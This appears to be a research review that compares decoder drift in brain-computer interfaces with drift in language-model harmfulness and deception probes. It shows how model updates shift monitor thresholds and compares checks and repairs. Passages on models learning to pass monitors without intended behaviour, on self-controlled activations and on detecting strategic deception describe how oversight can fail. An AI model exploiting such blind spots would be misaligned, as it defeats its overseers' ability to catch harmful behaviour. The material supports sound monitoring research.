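Tracking the mean score misplaces the threshold when one class becomes more common, for the same reason that re-centring EEG by its average covariance failed when 80% of the trials were left-hand ones. Suppose scores average 1 for "left" and −1 for "right", with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 0. The decoder misreads 16% of the trials in each class. If the user then turns left 80% of the time, the average score rises to 0.6, although the brain signals for each direction have not changed. The software subtracts this 0.6, and the decoder then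 misreads 34% of the left turns and 5% of the right turns. The overall error rate rises from 16% to 29%.

The correction even moves the threshold the wrong way. When "left" is four times as likely as "right", the best threshold is the score that any one left trial is a quarter as likely to produce as any one right trial. That score is −ln(4)/2, or −0.69, and using it would lower the overall error rate to 11%.

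Chu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rectifying Geometric Misalignment*, tested re-centring on unbalanced data from 21 people. They removed trials until the rarer movement had only 10% to 40% as many trials as the more common one. The re-centred decoder did worse than a neural network without adaptation, by a similar amount at every ratio. The network also had a different architecture, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of re-centring.

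Their own repair gives cleaner evidence because it starts from the same trained decoder. After re-centring, it applies a second correction, fitted to the latest 32 trials to make the decoder's predictions confident for each trial but varied across trials. On one data set, accuracy was more than 15% higher than with standard re-centring.

The repair extends *SPDIM* (2024), which fits the same kind of correction to a whole recording and names sleep staging as another task with unequal classes. Both versions still push predictions towards equal class frequencies, because the fit favours varied predictions, and predictions are most varied when every class comes up equally often. The fit also favours confident predictions, but this can counteract the push only if the classes are clearly separated.

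The problem disappears if the researcher knows the proportions. Hübner, Verhoeven and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from label proportions in brain-computer interfaces*, adapted a BCI based on responses to stimuli so that a method that uses no labels is guaranteed to find the true class averages. Suppose the user attends to 40% of the stimuli in one series and 10% in another, and the average scores are 0.8 and 0.2. A difference of 30 percentage points changes the average by 0.6, so the class averages must differ by 2, which makes them 2 for attended stimuli and 0 for the rest. An operator of a monitor doesn't know what share of user requests is harmful, but can keep a set of prompts in which that share is zero.

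### How a shift changes a monitor's error rates

Suppose a monitor's scores for benign prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for harmful prompts follow one with a mean of 2.5 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the benign prompts.

| Shift of all scores | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
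| None | 1.0% | 57% | 0.96 |
| Up by 0.5 | 3.4% | 75% | 0.96 |
| Up by 1 | 9.2% | 88% | 0.96 |
| Down by 0.5 | 0.2% | 37% | 0.96 |

An upward shift in all scores multiplies the false-positive rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. A shift of 0.5 multiplies a rate of 1% by 3.4 and a rate of 5% by 2.5.

### Frozen thresholds on 16 real updates

Shire and Kim measured this effect on 16 updates between publicly released models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they trained harmfulness probes on the old model, set a threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the probes and threshold unchanged to the new model. They tested two of the updates on a second set of prompts, for a total of 18 tests.

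The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one. AUC changed by at most 0.0058. The table lists eight of the tests and the factor by which the false-positive rate changed in each.

| Update | False-positive rate | True-positive rate before | True-positive rate after | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat (Aegis 2.0 prompts) | × 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | −0.006 |
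| Mistral 7B, base to chat (WildGuardMix prompts) | × 9.5 | 71.3% | 89.4% | −0.004 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | × 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | +0.001 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to SFT | × 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | +0.003 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | × 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | × 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | +0.004 |
| OLMo 2 7B, SFT to DPO | × 1.05 | 82.9% | 83.7% | 0.000 |
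| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | × 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | −0.004 |

The first row is the update that raised the rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. The factor of 17.4 is an average over many random splits of the benign prompts, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these two rates. For a service with 100,000 benign requests a day, the update would mean about 15,000 false flags instead of 1,000. The rate after the update was even higher for harmless prompts that sound dangerous. At one of Mistral's middle layers, the probe flagged 5% of them before the update and 48% after.

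The last row shows a more dangerous failure, because the monitor now missed nearly two thirds of the harmful prompts. An operator who tracked only complaints about false flags would have thought the monitor had improved.

Most of the large increases came from updates that began with a base model. The rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in which both models read raw text, and all eight started from a base model. In the nine tests with chat formatting, mostly updates of models that were already assistants, the rate doubled twice and fell to half or less once. The four later post-training steps of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, another open model, changed the rate by a factor of only 0.78 to 1.06. This fits the other evidence that supervised fine-tuning moves probe directions most.

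But the format changed along with the kind of update, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Where the probe reads the prompt also matters. When Shire and Kim used the last position instead of averaging over the user's text, the rate did not double in any of the nine chat-format tests, but it fell to half or less in two more of them. They also reselected the layers for this test.

The purpose of the fine-tuning also mattered a lot. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model with LoRA for 25 steps on general instructions or safety data. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate rose to 1.6 times its target after the general training and 21 times after the safety training. At the layer chosen for the probe, both kinds of training moved the average benign activation almost at right angles to w. But the safety shift was 51 units long and had a cosine of 0.041 with w, so it moved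 the average about 2.1 units along w, compared with −0.04 units for the general training.

The damage was greatest after 25 training steps and smaller after 100 and 400, so a developer needs to run the check even after a brief update. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

With a looser threshold, set for a target of 5%, the rate at least doubled in five of the 18 tests, down from ten. The looser threshold helps less than that drop may suggest, because the five tests where the rate no longer doubled had all shown moderate increases before, by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2, and their rates still rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8.

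### Mean and spread

A common shift alone does not explain these results well, because updates also stretch or squeeze the scores. Shire and Kim therefore describe an update by the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores, μ₀ and σ₀ before it and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. Their two-moment model turns each old score s into

s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀)σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the results reach the old threshold. Suppose the benign scores of the example shift up by 0.5 and their standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.3. An old score of 1.40 then becomes 2.33, so every benign prompt that used to score at least 1.40 sets off the monitor, which is 8.0% of them. The shift alone would give 3.4% and the wider spread alone 3.7%. If the same formula applies to harmful prompts, AUC does not change.

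In the chat-format tests, the model predicted the change in false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer. A model that included the shift in scores but not the change in their spread was that close in 73.0%. Many of the 63 rates had hardly moved, so they were easy to predict. For the 22 that had moved, the full model was that close in 77.3% and the shift-only model in 40.9%, which is a clearer sign that the spread matters. The model explains changes only after the fact, because it takes μ₁ and σ₁ from the same prompts whose false-positive rate it calculates.

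A developer can use the same idea to check a monitor after an update without any new labels. The check puts stored benign prompts through the new model and uses the normal distribution to estimate the factor by which the false-positive rate has changed:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

Here T is the threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example, G is 8. Shire and Kim tried this check and several alternatives on 156 combinations of update and layer from the raw-text tests.

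| Check | Alarms when the rate had doubled or halved | Alarms when it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated factor G | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Counting stored benign prompts above T | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| Test for any change in the distribution of scores | 96.6% | 45.7% |
| Large drop in AUC or a low AUC, by Duan's limits | 1.9% | 0% |

Counting the stored prompts that score above the threshold works about as well as the formula. With 1,000 stored prompts, only about ten lie above the threshold at first, so the count is noisy. The formula uses all 1,000 scores but becomes inaccurate if the highest ones don't follow a bell curve. The general test for a changed distribution also reacts to score changes far below the threshold, which don't affect flags. Comparing whole activations can miss a change in the false-positive rate. In the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the similarity score (centred kernel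 alignment) never fell below 0.99 at any layer, yet the false-positive rate tripled.

### What the reference data must look like

After a check raises an alarm, the developer can choose among several repairs that need no new labels. The table gives Shire and Kim's results for the nine raw-text tests. A rate of 1 means the false-positive rate is back at its target.

| Repair | Reference data | Condition | Rate relative to target |
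|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Benign prompts, stored or fresh | They resemble the benign prompts in real use | 0.96 to 1.02 |
| Same rank in traffic | Unlabelled requests from before and after the update | The share of harmful requests has not changed | 0.98 to 1.09 if it holds, 0.12 to 0.31 if the share rises from 1% to 5% |
| New averages and spreads for the activations | Any prompts | Their mix of classes matches the probe's training data | 1.01 to 1.71 if it holds, 4.7 to 24.4 on traffic with 1% harmful requests |
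| Realignment | The same prompts in both models | The map preserves the highest benign scores | Off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine tests (ridge) or six (rotation) |

Setting a new threshold is the simplest repair. The developer runs 1,000 benign prompts through the updated model and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them reach. The results in the table are averages over many random draws, but a single developer has only one. By standard order statistics, a threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores has a true false-positive rate between 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to 0.7% to 1.3%.

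A new threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the detection rate. After Mistral's update, the old threshold caught 79.1% of harmful prompts on Aegis 2.0, up from 39.6%. The new threshold caught 35.1%. The update had therefore made the probe slightly worse at this false-positive rate, and the apparent gain came entirely from flagging more prompts of all kinds, harmless ones included. In most of the other tests, the detection rate stayed close to or above its old level. Measuring the detection rate requires labeled harmful prompts, which the developer may still have from training the probe.

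The stored prompts must also come from the right population. Shire and Kim drew theirs from the same collection as the prompts they used to measure the result. They cite an anonymous submission, *The base case*, in which matching the old threshold's decisions on benign inputs restored the rate only when those inputs came from the population used to set the threshold. If a chatbot for schools gains customers in computer security, its old benign prompts no longer show how often the monitor will flag legitimate questions.

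A developer can use live traffic, which is always up to date, to choose a new threshold that flags the same share of requests as the old one did before the update. However, this makes the monitor less sensitive when harmful requests become more common, which is the same mistake as tracking the mean when one command becomes more frequent. In the example with harmful scores around 2.5, a monitor flags 1.56% of traffic when 1% of requests are harmful. If the harmful share rises to 5%, keeping the flagged share at 1.56% raises the threshold to 3.05, and detection drops from 57% to 29%. Shire and Kim's probes caught between 21% and 32% of harmful prompts in this situation.

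Recomputing the averages and spreads of the activations is the closest counterpart to mean tracking in a BCI, and it fails in the same way. Shire and Kim's probes subtract the average activation of their training prompts, half of which were harmful. In the example, that average corresponds to a score of 1.25, midway between the classes. Ordinary traffic is almost all benign, so its average corresponds to a score of about 0. Subtracting the traffic average instead raises every score by about 1.25, which raises the false-positive rate to 14% even if the model has not changed. In eight of the nine tests, this repair worked worse than leaving the monitor unchanged. The method works much better when the probe's own training prompts are the reference, because the classes are then balanced again.

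Realignment can preserve how a probe ranks inputs and still leave its threshold wrong. Shire and Kim fitted the maps on stored benign prompts for their 18 tests and nine fine-tuned models, making 27 comparisons. The realigned probes met Duan's AUC criteria in every comparison, as the frozen probes already had. But the false-positive rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 comparisons with a ridge map, a regression that penalises large entries, and in 13 with a map restricted to rotations and reflections.

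One likely reason is that a regression predicts averages, so its predictions vary less than the real activations. If a map moves every score 10% closer to the benign average, the order of the scores stays the same, but the share of benign prompts above the threshold falls from 1% to 0.5%. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Shire and Kim's predictions about this shrinkage had mixed results. For the ridge maps, the mean and spread of the scores also explained the new rate in only about 60% of cases on released models, which suggests that the maps distorted the highest scores in other ways.

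A developer who realigns a probe therefore still needs to set a new threshold, using the mapped scores of benign prompts that were not used to fit the map. With about 4,000 coordinates, a map fitted to only 1,000 prompts fits them much better than it fits new prompts, so a threshold chosen on the original 1,000 would be wrong for new ones.

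## Where brains and language models differ

A developer can run the same prompts through an old and a new model, which nobody can do with a brain. A BCI can infer a user's target from the way the user corrects the cursor, but a probe has no comparable signal. Differences like these determine which remedies work for each system.

### Access and repetition

Electrodes record only a tiny part of the brain. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) used 100 to 200 neurons per mouse, while a typical neuron in the cortex receives at least ten times as many inputs. Such a small sample makes drift look worse. Keeping a linear decoder up to date required changing its weights by about 10% a day, but less than 4% was enough with an artificial population of 1,238 neurons pooled from several mice.

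*Causes and consequences of representational drift* (Rule, O'Leary and Harvey, 2019) describes one reason brain decoders drift. Suppose two neurons encode a location by the sum of their activity. On Monday they fire at rates of 3 and 7, and on Friday at 6 and 4. The sum is still 10, but an electrode that records only the first neuron shows its rate doubling.

A probe reads every coordinate of the activation at its layer, so it cannot miss half of such a sum. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists this complete access and the absence of measurement noise among the main differences between the two fields. Neurons can respond differently even when an experimenter repeats an experiment exactly, whereas a model run again with the same weights, text and settings computes the same activations, apart from rounding differences.

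Paired realignment and the threshold check with stored prompts both rely on running exactly the same inputs again. If a prompt's score changes between two versions of a model, the update caused the change. In a BCI, the same change could come from the electrodes, the user's behaviour or chance. But repeating prompts does not replace testing varied ones, because running the same 1,000 benign prompts twice gives no better estimate of a 1% false-positive rate than running them once.

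Some language models are available only through a company's interface, as *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* points out, and outsiders who get only text cannot run a probe. Language models may pack more features into overlapping directions than brains do, as *NeuroAI for AI Safety* notes. Suppose a harmfulness probe's weight vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.1 with a direction for medical vocabulary. A fine-tune that moves activations 10 units along that direction then shifts the probe's score by 1, although nothing about harmfulness has changed.

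### Known and unknown moments of change

A brain never stops changing. *Representational drift* (Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey, 2022) reports that only a few neurons change their responses from one day to the next, but after several weeks a mostly new set carries the same information. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that this turnover may help the brain store new associations without overwriting old ones. If so, drift will continue for as long as the animal learns.

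BCIs need continuous tracking because nobody knows when the signals will shift. A language model's developer can test every probe before releasing an update, so continuous tracking is unnecessary. It would also work less well, because it relies on each change being small, and a single release can rotate a probe's direction by 35 degrees.

The input to a model, however, changes without notice, and the change can happen within a few messages. This makes drift harder to handle in a monitor than in a brain decoder. A developer who tested probes only after updates would have missed the truth probe's reversal in the chakras conversation. Realignment and a new threshold come too late unless someone has already noticed the problem. Of the four remedies, only training the probe on many kinds of context beforehand does not require knowing when the change happens.

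### Labels for intentions

In BCI calibration, the on-screen cue supplies the label for the user's intention. The label is usually right, although the user may be inattentive or try a different strategy. In free use, the intention is harder to know. *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* warns that adapting a decoder may not be feasible when nobody can reasonably estimate the user's goal.

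People can label a harmful request by reading it, but deception is harder to label because the label depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to test a detector of strategic deception. They define strategic deception as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome.

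A false answer is not enough to show that a model is trying to deceive, as a comparison with animals illustrates. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model that researchers have fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be closer to the opossum. To find out, researchers have to vary the situation. For example, a dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play, and keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner, has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

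Role-play and changes of belief make labelling harder still. Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds, such as labelling falsehoods instead of deception, using the model's written reasoning, or fine-tuning models to deceive. They find these valuable but probably insufficient on their own.

This weakens the most reliable remedy, training a new probe. Duan's new probes recovered nearly all of the lost AUC because the labels described the prompts and so stayed valid after the update. To train a new deception probe, a developer would need fresh examples of the new model deceiving someone. Realignment can fit its map without such examples, but checking the result still requires them. Setting a new threshold requires only negative examples, but somebody still has to know which answers were honest. Answers to simple factual questions may qualify, but they provide little evidence about the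 false-positive rate in negotiations or role-play.

### How the brain may keep reading a drifting code

The mice in Rule and colleagues' data kept running the maze well while the neurons that encoded their position changed. Other brain areas presumably still read that position correctly, although a fixed decoder could not.

Geometry explains part of this, because a linear readout, such as a probe, responds only to changes along its weight vector. If that vector has length 1, a random change of length 1 in the activity of n neurons typically moves the output by about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 neurons. Neuroscientists call the directions that leave the output unchanged the null space. But some of the drift in the mice lay outside it, so Driscoll and colleagues conclude that the brain must somehow counteract the resulting errors.

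Small corrections could be enough to keep up with drift. Rule and colleagues simulated a linear decoder that adjusted its weights slightly after every error. In one mouse, it tracked the animal's position for 12 days by changing its weights by about 10% a day. When they replaced the real drift with random drift, the same learning rule needed changes of 93% a day to do equally well. The real drift evidently had a structure that made it easier to track.

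This reader needed the mouse's true position, which may not be available to a neuron deep in the brain. Rule, O'Leary and Harvey therefore propose that brain areas correct one another. Each area would learn to predict the activity of the areas connected to it. If one area drifted, the predictions would fail, and the errors would guide changes in the connections. They offer this as an idea for future experiments.

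*Self-healing codes* (Rule and O'Leary, 2022) showed in simulations that a reading neuron could even train itself. For example, a neuron might respond to one spot in the maze because ten input cells are active there. If one stops responding, the other nine still make the neuron fire at that spot, but more weakly. The drop triggers learning, which strengthens the connections from the cells that are active when the neuron fires. These include any cell that has newly started to respond at that spot, so the neuron regains a tenth input.

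The table shows what happened when they added one mechanism at a time.

| How the reading neurons adjust | Result as the inputs drift |
|---|---|
| Fixed connections | Responses fade |
| Restore their usual level of activity | Responses recover, but eventually for a random new location |
| Also strengthen inputs that are active when they fire | A neuron keeps its location after all 100 inputs have changed twice, but the code degrades later |
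| Also compete with one another | The neurons still cover the whole track, but some swap locations |
| Also use a fixed internal model of how their responses relate | Responses stay in place for much longer |

The last row holds only if the connections that store the internal model do not drift themselves, an assumption that Rule and O'Leary acknowledge. Nobody knows what coordinates such corrections in a real brain. These theories also explain more about navigation and memory than about the signals that most motor BCIs read, because motor areas usually drift little.

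Rule and O'Leary compare their mechanism to the recalibration of BCIs, and a probe could work the same way. It would label the new activations with its own scores and refit its weights to those labels. The simulations suggest that this works while most readings are still right, but errors accumulate over many rounds. A developer who has kept the old model can avoid these accumulated errors by using the old probe's scores on that model as labels, as realignment does.

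### Layers that train together

In a language model, too, each layer reads what earlier layers have added to the residual stream. Fine-tuning usually adjusts many layers together to reduce the error in the model's output. If an early layer starts to represent harmfulness along a new direction, the same training can adjust later layers to read it along that direction. The training does not update the probe, so the probe could fail while the model keeps behaving well.

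This is an argument from how training works, not an experimental finding. Duan's results are compatible with it, because the information had moved without disappearing. But they would look the same if the later layers had never used the direction the probe read.

Researchers could test the argument by changing a fine-tuned model's activations along the old and new directions and comparing the effects on its answers. If the later layers have followed the change, the new direction should have the larger effect. Maruyama and Pace's steering results fit this prediction, since directions from post-trained checkpoints influenced refusals much more than directions from earlier checkpoints did. However, post-training had also taught the model to refuse, which could explain the difference even if the code had not moved.

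If later layers can adjust to the change, even a direction that the model relies on can rotate without spoiling the output. A probe that reads such a direction therefore still needs checking. Conversely, post-training in Laubrock's experiments largely left the representation of a text in place but changed how the model used it to answer.

### Users who learn their decoder

A BCI user can make up for a poor decoder by learning to produce signals it can decode accurately. In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, Ganguly and Carmena trained decoders on monkeys' arm movements, then kept the decoders fixed for up to 19 days while the monkeys moved a cursor with their brain activity. The monkeys improved with practice and eventually controlled the cursor well from the first minutes of each session.

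One monkey learned to use a decoder whose weights the researchers had shuffled. This decoder could no longer predict arm movements, yet the monkey completed 94% of trials correctly from the third to the eighth day.

Replacing a familiar decoder can therefore do harm. When Ganguly and Carmena switched to a newly trained one, the monkeys' performance dropped, and it recovered quickly when they restored the old decoder. With a new decoder every day, performance varied more and no stable pattern of brain activity emerged. These results come from small groups of neurons that the researchers could record throughout. Keeping the old weights is less useful if the electrodes pick up different cells each day.

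People can also learn to control an EEG decoder. Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues (2018), in *The Cybathlon BCI race*, prepared two men with tetraplegia for the 2016 race and recalibrated each man's decoder only twice over several months. Between the first four and the last four sessions, the accuracy of their commands rose from 53.8% to 93.8% for one man and from 81.9% to 96.8% for the other. One man won the race. The other set the fastest qualifying time, 90 seconds, but lost control in the final and took 190 seconds.

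The study had no control group, and recalibration probably contributed to the gains. But the brain signals for imagined hand and foot movements also became easier to tell apart, which suggests that the men themselves had learned.

Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) prove in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that, under their model's assumptions, a decoder that adapts along with its user cannot outperform the best possible fixed decoder used by someone who has learned it perfectly. In practice, nobody knows that fixed decoder in advance. Gillam (2026) reports in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* that a University of Washington team treats the user and an adaptive decoder as two players in a cooperative game. The team tested this with a cursor that people controlled through their forearm muscles, and could predict how changes to the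 decoder would affect performance.

In these experiments, the user and the decoder serve the same goal. By contrast, a language model trained to pass a monitor's checks may learn to pass them without behaving as its developers intended.

Researchers have also tested whether models can influence their own activations during a conversation, without training. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) adapted neurofeedback, in which people try to change a measure of their own brain activity, and reported that models could do something similar with their activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) concludes that such results could have a more superficial explanation. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), three of ten models showed small but significant control when the text was held fixed. Control this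 limited may not yet threaten monitors, but larger models could behave differently.

BCI users have to relearn a new decoder, which is a reason to keep the old one even when a new one would fit the latest data better. A probe that only monitors a finished model has no such user, so a developer can replace it as often as the labeled data allows. PRI-T, the BCI method that infers the user's target, also has no counterpart for such a probe, because the model gets no feedback from the probe and so does not correct its errors.

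### The same formula for any signal

Defenders of the comparison can reply that a fixed linear reader computes w·x + b whatever produces x. Rule and colleagues chose a linear decoder for their mouse data because it can model a single neuron that adds up its inputs. The same formula describes such a neuron, a brain decoder and a probe, so anything that follows from the formula alone holds for all three.

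The best support for the reply is that mean tracking misplaced the threshold in both BCIs and Shire and Kim's probes because the mix of classes changed.

The null-space calculation also applies to language models. With about 4,000 coordinates, a random change in activations would typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,000, or 0.016, with a probe's weight vector. In Shire and Kim's Mistral model, the shift caused by safety training had a cosine of 0.041, about 2.6 times the typical value for a random change. The comparison is rough because activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

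The formula cannot predict which change will occur. Correcting the bias would be a sensible first step for the two paralysed men whom Natraj and colleagues studied, but it could not have restored the AUCs of Duan's probes.
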